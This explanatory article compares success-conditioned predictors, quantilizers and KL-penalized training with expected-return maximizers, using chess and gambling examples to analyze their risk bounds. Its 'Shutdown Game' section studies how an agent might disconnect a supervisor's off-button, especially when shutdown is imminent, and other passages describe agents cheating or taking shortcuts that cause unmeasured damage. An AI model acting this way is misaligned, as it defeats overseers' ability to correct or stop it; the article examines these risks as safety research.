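# Are Success-Conditioned Predictors Safer or More Reckless Than Expected-Return Maximizers?

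## Two ways to choose an action

A predictive model is a program that learns from many past cases how probable each continuation of a situation is. Language models predict the next piece of a text, and some chess programs predict the next move of a game. A user can also choose actions with such a model by describing a situation that turned out well, having the model predict what someone in that situation did, and carrying out the prediction. Researchers disagree about whether this is safer or more reckless than the standard alternative, a system that picks the action with the highest average score.

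Chess is convenient for comparing the two because there is an enormous record of human games, each with a result. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) trained a chess model on 1.07 billion human games from the website Lichess. White won 49.1 percent of them, Black won 44.7 percent, and 6.2 percent were draws. A programmer can use a model of this kind to choose a move by predicting what a player who goes on to win would do, or by estimating which move has the highest average return, which is a claim about chess rather than about people.

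Two chess programs illustrate the difference. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing against itself, contains a network that tries to predict the best move. Maia, a chess engine that imitates people, uses the same design, but its network learned from human games to predict the move a person made. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that Maia got worse at predicting human moves when it used tree search, which makes engines strong by methodically exploring possible lines of play.

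The best-known case in which the two answers differ comes from the board game Go. *AlphaGo* (Hassabis, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained a network on 30 million moves by human experts until it predicted the human move 57 percent of the time. DeepMind wanted to beat the best players, "not just mimic them", so it then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error for reward. In the second game of AlphaGo's later match against the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move was one that Google estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Lee won the fourth game with the help of a move that Google gave the same odds, so a move's rarity alone doesn't show that a machine chose it. A system that only predicts human moves would almost never play either one.

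### Policies, returns and success

A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each situation, or "state". The probability of action a in state s is usually written π(a|s). The base policy, or prior, written π0, is the policy that a predictive model learns from its data, before anyone conditions it on an outcome. For a chess model, it gives the probability that the people in the data would play each move in a given position.

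The return is the total reward collected over one run of a task, such as the final score in a video game. In chess it is usually 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. A success criterion defines which outcomes count as success, such as a won game, a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a return above some threshold. The success rate, written P(S), is the probability of success under the base policy. If success means winning and the model reproduces its data faithfully, White's success rate in Badanin's games is 49.1 percent.

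An expected-return maximizer chooses the action with the highest average return:

a* = argmax over a of E[return | s, a]

Here E stands for the average over everything that may follow the action. A success-conditioned predictor samples its action from a different distribution, π+. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, defines π+ as the probability that the base policy took action a in state s, given that the run ended in success. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, turns the definition into something that one can calculate:

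π+(a|s) = π0(a|s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

The fraction is the chance of success after action a divided by the average chance of success in that state. An action gains probability if it does better than average and loses probability if it does worse. The formula multiplies the fraction by the base policy, which does not appear in the maximizer's rule.

Some chess models already provide both quantities. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, a successor to Maia that predicts the human move correctly 57.1 percent of the time. One output of the network predicts the move, which gives π0(a|s). Another predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, which gives P(success | s). Running the network on the position after each candidate move also gives P(success | s, a).

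Suppose White has three sensible moves, with the invented numbers below. For simplicity, a win counts as 1 and anything else as 0, so a move's average return equals its chance of winning.

| Move | Base policy π0 | Chance of winning after the move | Success-conditioned policy π+ | Expected-return maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a knight | 70% | 50% | 71.3% | 0% |
| Trade queens | 28% | 44% | 25.1% | 0% |
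| Sacrifice a rook, a strong idea that few players find | 2% | 89% | 3.6% | 100% |

The average chance of winning under the base policy is 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.28 × 0.44 + 0.02 × 0.89 = 0.491. The formula therefore gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.02 × 0.89 / 0.491, or about 3.6 percent. A player who follows π+ for this one move and then plays on as before wins 49.9 percent of the time, a gain of less than one percentage point, while the maximizer wins 89 percent of the time. Russo gives a more extreme example, in which the base policy picks equally often between two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, which closes one hundredth of the gap to the best choice.

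π+ describes only games that White won, yet a player who follows it wins about half the time, because P(success | s, a) reflects everything that came after the move in the record, including the opponent's blunders. It also reflects the skill of the people who tend to choose the move. If strong players favour a certain quiet move and then outplay their opponents for forty moves, the move will look good in the data, even if a beginner would gain nothing from it. Monroe and colleagues feed both players' ratings into their model, which removes part of this distortion but not the effect of luck.

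### Where designers use the method

Designers have arrived at this rule, or at something close to it, by several routes:

- Agents that take a return as a command. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed to stop predicting rewards and to feed them in as instructions, such as a certain amount of reward within a certain time. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, made a working version and found it competitive on some tasks with established methods. Decision transformers followed in 2021.
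- Language models that learn from their own successes. Engineers let a model answer many problems, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the model to imitate those. Russo counts among the examples STaR, in which a model trains on its own written reasoning when the reasoning led to a correct answer, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.
- Prompts that request an expert's work. In the chess tests of *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), the prompts that worked best told a language model that it was a chess grandmaster and restricted it to a list of legal moves.

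The grandmaster prompt fits the formula only loosely. It conditions on the player being a grandmaster, who would usually win, and not on winning itself. Fine-tuning is a closer fit. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and π0 is the model's distribution over next tokens before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, users don't need to mention success in the prompt, because the new weights already approximate π+.

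Upside-down reinforcement learning gets its training examples by relabelling an agent's past behaviour. Whatever the agent did between any two moments is a correct response to the command to collect the reward it actually collected, in the time it actually took. By Schmidhuber's count, a single run of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million such examples. Ordinary supervised learning can then fit a network that maps commands to actions.

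A decision transformer is a sequence model that predicts the next action from the history and a requested return. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) wrote each recorded run as a sequence with three entries per time step: the reward still to come, the state and the action. They trained a network with the same design as the GPT language models to predict the actions. An operator gives the trained network a starting state and a target return. The network outputs an action, the environment responds with a reward and a new state, the program subtracts that reward from the target, and the cycle repeats until the run ends. Success here means matching the requested return.

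Chen and colleagues trained the model only on random walks through a small graph. When they requested the highest possible return, the model produced shortest paths. On a standard benchmark of simulated robot tasks, it had the top score in most cases against methods that estimate the value of actions. They also tried a cruder procedure, imitating only the best 10, 25 or 40 percent of the recorded runs. Where data were plentiful, this could also match or beat the other methods, which suggests that much of the gain on such tasks comes from selecting the good runs.

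### The two claims

The case that success-conditioned predictors are safer rests on the factor π0. Suppose a chess program could win by tampering with the clock. Hardly anyone does this in a billion ordinary games, so the base policy gives it a tiny probability, and conditioning on a win starts from that tiny probability. A maximizer isn't tied to the base policy, so it tampers if tampering wins more often than playing. Russo makes the argument most exact by proving that conditioning on success gives the largest improvement available within a certain distance of the base policy, and that exact conditioning cannot lower the success rate. According to Russo, when the method fails, it barely changes the behaviour, as in the case of the two nearly equal options. The proposal for quantilizers, systems that sample at random from the best fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, relies on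 similar reasoning.

Those who expect recklessness look at the other factor. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) argues that a return-conditioned agent treats every run that reached the target as an expert example, although some of those runs contained poor decisions and succeeded by chance. For example, a chess player may offer an unsound sacrifice and win because the opponent misses the refutation. Conditioning on wins keeps this game and discards the games in which the same sacrifice lost. More data does not help, because such wins make up the same proportion of a larger record. A maximizer would average over the wins and losses and avoid the sacrifice. Schmidhuber's original report had already discussed how to keep a network from being "misled by a few lucky past experiences". Early results did little to expose the problem because, as Paster and colleagues point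 out, most benchmark tasks at the time involved little or no chance.

The two claims are mathematically compatible, and Russo's paper supports both. His guarantee holds when the success criterion agrees with what the designers want to improve. He also shows that a very high threshold on the return can favour actions with a poor average and a wide spread of results, and that performance can then fall below that of the base policy. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the conditions under which people will use the method, and four of these conditions matter most.

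A success-conditioned predictor's choices depend partly on what counts as success. White succeeds in 49.1 percent of Badanin's games if only a win counts, and in 55.3 percent if a draw counts too. A player who needs only a draw has much less reason to gamble. The rarity of success also matters, because the formula for a move's probability given success divides by the overall success rate. If that rate is near one half, no move can become much more than twice as probable as before. If success comes once in a thousand games, a move can become up to a thousand times as probable. The calculation is the same whether skill or luck produced the successes.

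The total shift also depends on how many times the conditioning takes place. Badanin's games average 66.5 half-moves, or about 33 decisions per player, and a small shift at each decision can add up to a large one over the game. Designers who train a model on its own wins may also repeat the procedure, using the π+ from one round as the π0 for the next.

The last condition is what the base policy contains. Badanin kept only games in which both players were rated at least 1800, whereas Monroe and colleagues resampled theirs to give all skill levels equal weight. A winner's likely move in the same position can therefore differ between the two data sets. Conditioning on winning cannot produce a move that has zero probability under the base policy, however good or bad the move is. But if some winners in the data secretly used a computer, conditioning on winning makes that kind of cheating more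 likely.

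## How the base policy limits what conditioning can do

### A ceiling on every action

In the formula for π+, the chance of success after an action cannot exceed 1. No action can therefore become more probable than its base probability divided by the success rate:

π+(a) ≤ π0(a) / P(S)

Let c(a) be the average harm that follows action a, on any scale that starts at zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives the prior bound:

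average harm under π+ ≤ average harm under π0 / P(S)

The bound depends only on the base policy and the success rate, so it covers harms that nobody thought to measure.

Suppose that, under the base policy, one action in a million leads to disaster and the chance of success is 1 in 10. Conditioning on success then raises the disaster rate to at most 1 in 100,000. If the chance of success is 1 in 1,000, the limit is 1 in 1,000. If the chance of success is one in a million, the limit is 1, which every probability satisfies. An expected-return maximizer has no such limit at any success rate.

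The bound describes the worst case, in which every disastrous action also succeeds. Conditioning doesn't make disastrous actions more common if they succeed no more often than other actions, so the danger comes from harmful actions that work, such as tampering with the chess clock.

The bound also protects much better against rare acts than against common lapses. Suppose engineers test their software before release nine times out of ten, and success means meeting a deadline that only one project in ten meets. Skipping the tests has a base probability of 10 percent, so the bound is 10 percent divided by 10 percent, or 100 percent. If the projects that met the deadline were exactly those that skipped the tests, a success-conditioned predictor would always skip them.

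The relevant success rate is the one in the state where the choice takes place. In a chess position that players win once in a hundred games, conditioning on a win can multiply the probability of cheating by a hundred, compared with about two in an even position. The protection is therefore weakest when success is already unlikely, and it applies to only one choice at a time.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a system designed to have this kind of ceiling. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility, their average score on the designers' measure. It then keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the trusted distribution's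 probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

An action that meets the cutoff has probability π0(a)/q, and every other action has probability zero. By the same sum as before, the average of any non-negative cost grows by at most a factor of 1/q. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose average cost is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer, whose average cost is at most 100 times as high.

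Taylor also proved that no other policy scores higher under the same restriction, which is that no expected harm may exceed 1/q times its level under the base policy. If a system gave some action a probability above π0(a)/q, a harm caused only by that action would break this limit, so each action's probability can be at most π0(a)/q. A policy gets the highest score within these limits by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1, and this is what a quantilizer does.

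The invented chess position from earlier, with its strong rook sacrifice that only 2 percent of players find, shows the difference this makes:

| System | Largest possible increase in any cost | Probability of the sacrifice | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | none | 2% | 49.1% |
| Success-conditioned predictor | 2.04 times | 3.6% | 49.9% |
| Quantilizer, q = 49.1% | 2.04 times | 4.1% | 51.6% |
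| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 10 times | 20% | 57.8% |
| Expected-return maximizer | no limit | 100% | 89% |

At the same ceiling of 2.04, the quantilizer gains about three times as much as the success-conditioned predictor. The predictor still trades queens a quarter of the time, even though that is the weakest of the three moves, because players who trade queens often win too.

A designer can get Taylor's guarantee from a predictive model by defining success as an outcome in the best fraction q of all outcomes under the base policy. P(S) then equals q, and the prior bound becomes 1/q. A reader commenting on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about this connection, points out that building a quantilizer is trivial if the training data include rewards, because one can condition on a reward in the top 5 percent of those observed. The bound is then a factor of 20.

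Quantilizing and conditioning on success have the same guarantee on harm, but they can favor different actions. A quantilizer ranks actions by their average result, while conditioning selects outcomes, including lucky ones. The two methods coincide when each action has only one possible outcome.

### What the guarantee is worth

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether quantilizing adds much to a predictive model. Making q smaller makes the system more capable but raises the ceiling on expected harm by the same factor. It also takes a lot of computation, since a program that draws and scores samples to find actions in the best thousandth needs about a thousand samples for each one it keeps. One reply to the post says this is the wrong comparison, because a quantilizer is meant to be safer than a system with no trusted distribution behind it, not safer than the distribution itself.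 It also predicts that an unsafe trusted distribution would cause more trouble than the filtering.

How small q should be depends on how much harm the designers' measure leaves out. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, splits the value of an action into an explicit part, which the designers wrote down, and a hidden part, which they didn't. If the hidden part can only be a loss, and the trusted distribution loses at most k from it on average, then a q-quantilizer guarantees at least

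average explicit score − k/q

In the chess position, moving from plain imitation (q = 1) to q = 10 percent adds 8.7 percentage points to the chance of winning but raises the largest possible hidden loss from k to 10k. The quantilizer therefore has a better guarantee than imitation only if k is worth less than about one percentage point of winning chances. Maximizing has no guarantee for any positive k, because the whole hidden loss could come from the one action the maximizer picks.

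The formula fails if ordinary actions can also have large hidden benefits. Suppose half of the trusted actions do hidden good worth 100 and the other half do hidden harm worth 98, so a random action does slightly more good than harm on average. If the explicit score favours the harmful half, a quantilizer with q = 50 percent does harm worth 98 every time. Taylor's theorem still holds, since the average harm has only doubled, from 49 to 98, but the benefits that outweighed it are gone. Carey concludes that if hidden gains and losses can both be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation guarantees anything, and he thinks this describes fully general autonomous tasks, whose effects can spread without limit. MIRI lists the same weakness among the open problems. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* calls the idea more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

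Another objection is that a quantilizer is only an optimizer whose output is limited to a few bits. In a fixed list of plans drawn at random from the trusted distribution, about one plan in every 1/q is in the best fraction q, so the first such plan usually appears near position 1/q. Specifying that position takes about log2(1/q) bits, which is 10 bits for q = 1/1,000 and 20 bits for one in a million. An optimizer that may output only 10 bits can therefore score about as well as a 1/1,000-quantilizer. The critic who made this argument counted quantilizers as a failure because AI safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory.

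The equivalence concerns only scores, though, and the harm depends on what the list contains. If one in a million plans that people would make is disastrous, a list of 1,000 such plans has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a disastrous one, which is the prior bound again. If the list holds arbitrary computer programs, disastrous ones may be common among the high scorers, and a small budget gives little protection. The objection is therefore strong against a quantilizer over all possible strategies but much weaker against one that starts from human behaviour.

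### Maximizers with a penalty for straying

Engineers who train language models by reinforcement learning seldom maximize reward alone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, and the language model trains to score well on that prediction. The usual recipe adds a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it started with. The KL divergence of π from π0 is the average of log(π(x)/π0(x)) over texts x drawn from π. Training then maximizes

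average reward − β × KL(π, π0)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy for this objective is

π*(x) = π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here r(x) is the reward for text x, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the definition of the divergence into the objective and collecting terms gives β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*.

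This has the same form as the formula for π+, with a base probability multiplied by a measure of how good the result is. It can also be written as ordinary conditioning on the approval of a judge. The judge always passes the text with the highest possible reward and passes any other text with a probability that shrinks exponentially with its shortfall in reward, divided by β. The distribution of texts that pass is exactly π*, so a maximizer with a KL penalty is also a conditioned predictor. A yes-or-no requirement, such as never producing a curse word, doesn't need the judge because, as Korbak and colleagues note, one can remove the texts that break the rule and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

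The penalty strength, β, also limits how much more probable a text can become. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no text can become more than exp(1/β) times as probable as before. That limit is about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1, which would allow a one-in-a-million disaster to reach a probability of 2.2 percent. The policy approaches the base policy as β grows and the pure maximizer as β shrinks towards zero. Korbak and colleagues stress that without the penalty the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on a few that tie, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

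The form of the penalty matters. Carey considers agents that combine an action's score with a term for how familiar the action is, then take the action with the best total. These agents also settle on one fixed action, and the hidden loss from it can be arbitrarily large. The KL penalty avoids this because it depends on the whole distribution of texts, so it penalizes concentrating on one of them.

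### Conditioning as a cautious form of optimization

Russo approaches the question from the other side and asks what a success-conditioned predictor optimizes. Many methods in reinforcement learning look for the largest improvement they can make without moving the policy more than a set distance, because their estimates are only reliable near the behaviour that produced the data. The permitted area is called a trust region. Russo proves that conditioning on success solves a problem of this kind exactly, although nobody programs it to. The distance in his theorem is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

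χ²(π, π0) = sum over actions of (π(a) − π0(a))² / π0(a)

The divergence has the base probability in its denominator, so it grows much more when a policy shifts weight onto actions the base policy rarely takes than when it drops common ones. If the base policy chooses among three actions with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent, moving all the weight to one of the common actions gives a divergence of about 1, while moving it all to the rare action gives 49.

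The size of the trust region depends on action-influence, Russo's term for how much the choice of action matters to success under the base policy. In a given state, action-influence is the variance of the success chance across actions divided by the square of the average success chance. Russo proves that in every state it equals both the χ² distance from π0 to π+ and the relative improvement in the chance of success from following π+ for one decision.

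In the chess position, all three are 0.0165. Following π+ for one move raises a player's win rate from 49.1 to 49.9 percent, a relative gain of 1.65 percent. In Russo's example of two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, all three are only 0.0001.

When conditioning fails in Russo's account, it typically leaves the behaviour nearly unchanged. Engineers can detect this without new runs or new labels by comparing the old and new models' probabilities in the states that the successful runs visited. The distance between the two policies depends only on those probabilities, so the comparison gives an estimate of the improvement.

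A success-conditioned predictor tends to stay close to the base policy, so it keeps bad habits as well as good ones. If nearly everyone in the data took a small, pointless risk at the start of a game, nearly all the winners took it too, and the predictor will take it.

Russo also compares the χ² divergence with the KL divergence that most penalties use. Suppose a designer allows a divergence of at most 1, and the base policy takes some action once in a million times. The new policy may then take that action at most about 0.1 percent of the time under χ², but nearly 10 percent of the time under KL. This is because the KL divergence rises only with the logarithm of how many times more probable the action has become. Taking the action every time gives a KL divergence of 13.8 and a χ² divergence of about a million.

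### How far "conservative" goes

Russo calls success conditioning a conservative method, and the comparison supports him for a fixed divergence budget. But success conditioning doesn't have a fixed budget. The data determine the size of the trust region, and nothing prevents it from being very large.

Suppose only one action ever succeeds, and the base policy takes it once in a million times. The success rate is then at most one in a million, the action-influence is about a million, and the prior bound is empty. Every successful run in the record contains the rare action, so π+ takes it every time. With a budget of 1, the policy would have taken it 0.1 percent of the time. "Conservative" therefore means that the method never changes the policy by more than the improvement it gets in return, though that change can take it far from familiar behaviour.

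Designers want the policy to take a rare action every time if that action is a brilliant idea that one person in a million has. But if the action is a way of cheating, a policy conditioned on success will cheat as reliably as a maximizer would.

The other limit is that Russo's guarantee covers only the success rate, which won't fall, and not harms that the success criterion leaves out. Suppose 99.9 percent of attempts at a task use ordinary methods, which succeed 1 percent of the time, and 0.1 percent use a shortcut that always succeeds but damages something nobody measures. The overall success rate is about 1.1 percent. After conditioning, the predictor takes the shortcut 9.1 percent of the time, and its success rate rises to 10 percent. Russo's theorem holds and the result looks like a large improvement, but the damage is 91 times as frequent, which is the largest increase the prior bound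 allows when the original success rate is 1.1 percent. This can happen even when success is measured correctly, and measurement errors cause further problems.

Both results also assume that the system samples from π+ exactly, but a trained network only approximates it. Russo shows that when actions have predictable consequences, as in text generation, the network's success rate differs from that of π+ by at most the square root of half the excess prediction loss, meaning the loss beyond a perfect predictor's. This is much less reassuring about rare harms than about success. Suppose π+ would take a harmful action once in a million times, and the network takes it once in a thousand. For a single choice, this error adds only about 0.001 to the prediction loss. Russo's bound then keeps the success rate within about two percentage points of π+'s, although the harmful action is a thousand times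 too frequent. The prior bound therefore depends on the network estimating very small probabilities accurately, which ordinary training does little to ensure.

### The Shutdown Game

The forum post *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* applies the argument to a system's willingness to let people switch it off, which is part of what researchers mean by "corrigible". In its example, Player 1 plays an Atari video game and tries to get a high score. Player 2, a supervisor, can press a button that stops Player 1 and sets the score to zero, and does so in 1 percent of games. Player 1 can disconnect the button at any time without penalty.

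The best policy is to disconnect the button immediately, and according to the post, ordinary reinforcement learning should find it. But if players in the training data rarely disconnected the button, then high scorers rarely did either, so a decision transformer, which predicts what a high scorer would do, may leave the button alone. The post calls this a kind of "natural quantilisation".

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one player in 1,000 disconnects the button, and that doing so prevents interruptions and raises the chance of a high score from 19.8 to 20 percent. Conditioning on a high score then raises the probability of disconnecting from 0.1 percent to only 0.101 percent. The prior bound would have allowed about 0.5 percent, but the predictor stays far below that because disconnecting helps so little. A maximizer would disconnect the button every time for the same small advantage.

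According to the post, the example would probably break if Player 2 had to take two successive actions to shut Player 1 down. The formula for π+ suggests why. After the first action, a game can hardly end in a high score unless Player 1 disconnects the button. The success rate in that state is very low, and most of the successes involve disconnecting. The predictor would therefore leave the button alone while shutdown is unlikely and resist once it is imminent, which is when the supervisor needs the button to work.

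Readers also objected in the comments that operators of a decision transformer can request any score, including one higher than any in the data. Suppose Player 2 may press the button at every time step, with a 1 percent chance each time, and that the requested score takes 1,000 steps of play. With the button connected, the chance of playing that long is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If one player in 1,000 disconnects the button and all else is equal, about 96 percent of the players who reach the score will have disconnected it. A model that has learned how the button works should predict this, even if it has never seen such a score. The prior bound doesn't prevent it, because the requested outcome occurs in at most about one run in 1,000. One commenter considers this a practical concern, since people will want results that nobody has achieved, and some of those may be nearly impossible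 for a system that people can interrupt.

The post suggests lowering the model's temperature, which makes probable outputs more probable and improbable ones rarer. Halving the usual temperature squares the odds, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of disconnecting falls to about one in a million. But if disconnecting is already the more likely choice, this makes it even more likely, raising the 96 percent chance to 99.8 percent.

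The author also doubts that a model would infer from ordinary games that a record score requires disconnecting the button. The model might correctly predict that disconnecting helps and still give the action a low probability, because players so rarely do it. Bayes' rule cannot settle this, since the data contain no such scores and so don't determine how players would have achieved them. The answer depends on how a particular network generalizes beyond its data, which the author regards as at least partly a question for experiments.

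## Why conditioning on success can favour gambles

The formula for π+ multiplies the base policy's probability for each action by the chance of success after that action. Depending on how the designer defines success, that chance can be higher for a bad gamble than for a good safe choice.

### One choice, three definitions of success

A player can either bank 1 point for certain or take a gamble that yields 10 points with a probability of 1 percent and nothing otherwise. The gamble yields 0.1 points on average, so an expected-return maximizer always banks. Suppose the people in the data banked half the time and gambled half the time. The base policy then averages 0.55 points.

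To build a success-conditioned predictor from these data, a designer has to decide which runs succeeded. One natural rule counts every run that scored at least 1 point. Banking always succeeds under this rule and gambling succeeds 1 percent of the time, so the probability that a successful player gambled is

0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.0099

The predictor therefore gambles about 1 percent of the time. If success means scoring 10 points, banking never succeeds. Everyone who succeeded had gambled, so the predictor always gambles.

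The designer can also label each run a success at random, with a probability equal to its return divided by 10. Banking a point then gets the label 10 percent of the time. A winning gamble always gets it and a losing gamble never does, so gambling gets it 1 percent of the time overall. The predictor therefore gambles in one run out of eleven, or about 9 percent.

| Definition of success | How often the predictor gambles | The same, if only 1 person in 1,000 gambled | Average return of the successful runs* | Average return of the predictor* |
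|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 point | 1.0% | 0.001% | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| Success with probability return/10 | 9.1% | 0.01% | 1.82 | 0.92 |
| 10 points | 100% | 100% | 10 | 0.10 |

*With half the people gambling.

Under the first two definitions, a rare gamble becomes even rarer. Under the third, its rarity makes no difference, as long as somebody in the data took it and won. If 1 person in 1,000 gambled, only 1 run in 100,000 scored 10 points, so the prior bound allows any action to become up to 100,000 times as probable.

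The last two columns differ because an agent can copy the actions taken in successful runs but can't reproduce the luck that helped them succeed. Russo calls this difference subtle and a potential source of errors. An engineer who looks only at the successful runs under the third definition sees an average of 10 points, a hundred times what the predictor will score on average.

Nobody would ask for 10 points in a game this small, because anyone can see that banking is better. In a large task, people can't easily tell which high scores came from luck, and it's natural to ask for the highest score on record. Chen and colleagues made a similar request in their graph test, but moving through that graph involved no chance.

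### What a threshold leaves out

When success means reaching a threshold, the formula for π+ becomes

π+(a) = π0(a) × P(return ≥ threshold | a) / P(return ≥ threshold)

This formula uses only an action's base probability and how often its return reaches the threshold, so it makes no difference how far the other returns fall below the threshold. If a losing gamble returned −1,000 points instead of 0, the gamble would average −989.9 points. The predictor would still gamble 1 percent of the time under "at least 1 point" and every time under "10 points". Even under "at least 1 point", those rare gambles would make it lose an average of 8.8 points per run. A maximizer would respond to the lower average, but its choice here would stay the same because it was already banking.

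The same threshold can make a predictor cautious in one situation and reckless in another. If banking gave 0.99 points instead of 1, it would no longer count as success under "at least 1 point", and the predictor would go from gambling 1 percent of the time to gambling every time. Similarly, for a chess player who must win the last game of a tournament, a draw is no better than a loss, so even a dubious attack can make sense. The player has a reason to gamble because only first place matters, but a designer who picked 1 point because it is a round number has no such reason to want the predictor to gamble.

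Selecting the best fraction of runs, as Chen and colleagues did when they imitated the top 10 percent, sets a threshold indirectly. The cross-entropy method, an older search procedure, repeats this selection many times. It samples proposed solutions, scores them, concentrates the search on a fixed percentage with the highest scores, and samples again. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) showed in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* that when the scores are noisy, this procedure optimizes a quantile, the score that a solution exceeds a given fraction of the time, rather than the average score.

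In the choice between banking and gambling, the search favours gambling if it keeps a smaller share of runs than the 1 percent of gambles that pay. If it keeps the top 0.5 percent, the share of gambles among the kept runs doubles each round, rising from 1 in 1,000 to all of them in ten rounds. If it keeps the top 2 percent, that share halves each round and gambling dies out. A gambler's 99.5th-percentile score is 10, which is better than banking, but the 98th-percentile score is 0, which is worse. The average scores, 0.1 for gambling and 1 for banking, don't affect the result.

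Goschin and colleagues also offer a variant, Proportional CE, that does optimize the average. In their tests on noisy problems, replacing the standard method with this variant could improve the solutions. Selecting good outcomes therefore doesn't have to favour luck, but the selection rule must account for how good each outcome was.

### Labels that preserve the average

Russo gives a general way to do this for success conditioning. The designer rescales returns to run from 0 to 1 and labels each run a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. The designer draws each label once and then treats it as a fact about the run. Russo calls these labels faithful because the success rate of any policy now equals its average return, so an improvement in one is an improvement in the other. The division by 10 in the example is a labelling of this kind. For a single decision, the formula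 for π+ becomes

π+(a) = π0(a) × E[return | a] / E[return]

with returns on the rescaled range. An action can gain probability only if its average return is higher than that of the base policy, and however spectacular its rare wins are, they count only through the average.

Faithful labels have a practical weakness because they may hardly change the policy. Suppose the rules of the game allowed penalties down to −1,000 points, although neither option ever incurred one. Rescaling would then have to fit the range from −1,000 to 10 between 0 and 1. Banking would earn the success label 99.1 percent of the time and gambling 99.0 percent. The predictor would gamble 49.98 percent of the time, almost as often as the people in the data. A maximizer would still bank, because adding a constant to every return and changing the scale doesn't affect which option has the highest average.

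Designers therefore have a good reason to use thresholds, which can separate the actions more sharply. Russo proves an identity that weighs this benefit against the risk. Call any other success criterion a proxy, and let the gain be the improvement in average return from following the conditioned policy for one decision. Then

gain with proxy / gain with faithful labels = (spread with proxy / spread with faithful labels) × correlation

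The spread, the square root of Russo's action-influence, measures how much a criterion differs between actions. The correlation, which he calls alignment, measures whether the actions that do well on the proxy also have high average returns. Both weight actions by their probability under the base policy.

For the choice between banking and gambling, the spread is 0.82 with faithful labels and 0.98 with "at least 1 point". Both criteria rank banking first, so the correlation is 1 for each, and the predictor gains 0.37 points with faithful labels and 0.44 with "at least 1 point". The spread is largest with "10 points", at 1.0, but the ranking is reversed, so the correlation is −1 and the predictor loses 0.45 points compared with the base policy.

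Russo illustrates the trade-off with 100 slot-machine arms that the base policy pulls equally often. One special arm pays close to its average of 0.9 on most pulls. The other 99 arms average 0.5 but are volatile, paying mostly near 0 or near 1. A moderate-to-high threshold does much better than faithful labels, because the special arm reliably exceeds it and most pulls of the other arms don't. If the threshold rises further, the method starts to select volatile arms, and its average return eventually falls below the base policy's.

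These figures assume that all 99 volatile arms have the same shape, taken from the middle of Russo's range. The base policy pulls the special arm 1 percent of the time. Conditioning with faithful labels raises this to 1.8 percent, and conditioning on a payoff above 0.85 raises it to 3.1 percent. With a threshold of about 0.97, the special arm and a volatile arm succeed equally often, so the rate stays at 1 percent. With a threshold of 0.99, a volatile arm succeeds 6.4 percent of the time and the special arm 1.5 percent, so the predictor pulls the special arm 0.24 percent of the time.

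In this example, results would improve steadily as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.85, and a designer might reasonably expect a higher threshold to improve them further. The success rate wouldn't show whether average return had fallen, since conditioning raises the success rate at every threshold. To find out, the designer would have to run the new policy and check its average return, or estimate each arm's average return from the record. Much of the appeal of success conditioning is that it avoids such estimates.

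### Exponential weighting

Every rule so far assigns each return a chance of counting as success. If w(y) is this chance for a return of y, then

π+(a) = π0(a) × E[w(return) | a] / E[w(return)]

For faithful labels, w is a straight line, and for a threshold it is a step. Economists use a similar curve, the utility function, to describe attitudes to risk. A person whose utility is a straight line cares only about the average outcome. If the curve bends upward, the person accepts some gambles that lose on average, and if it bends downward, the person declines some that gain on average. w plays the same role for a success-conditioned predictor, except that the predictor samples actions in proportion to their scores multiplied by their base probabilities, instead of always taking the best one.

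One widely used rule, the exponential of reward, bends upward everywhere. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews work that treats choosing actions as inference. Researchers add an imaginary observation to each time step, which records whether the step was "optimal" and is positive with probability exp(reward). (Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a valid probability, which can be ensured by subtracting a constant from all of them.) Conditioning on a positive observation at every step makes each run's probability proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its total reward.

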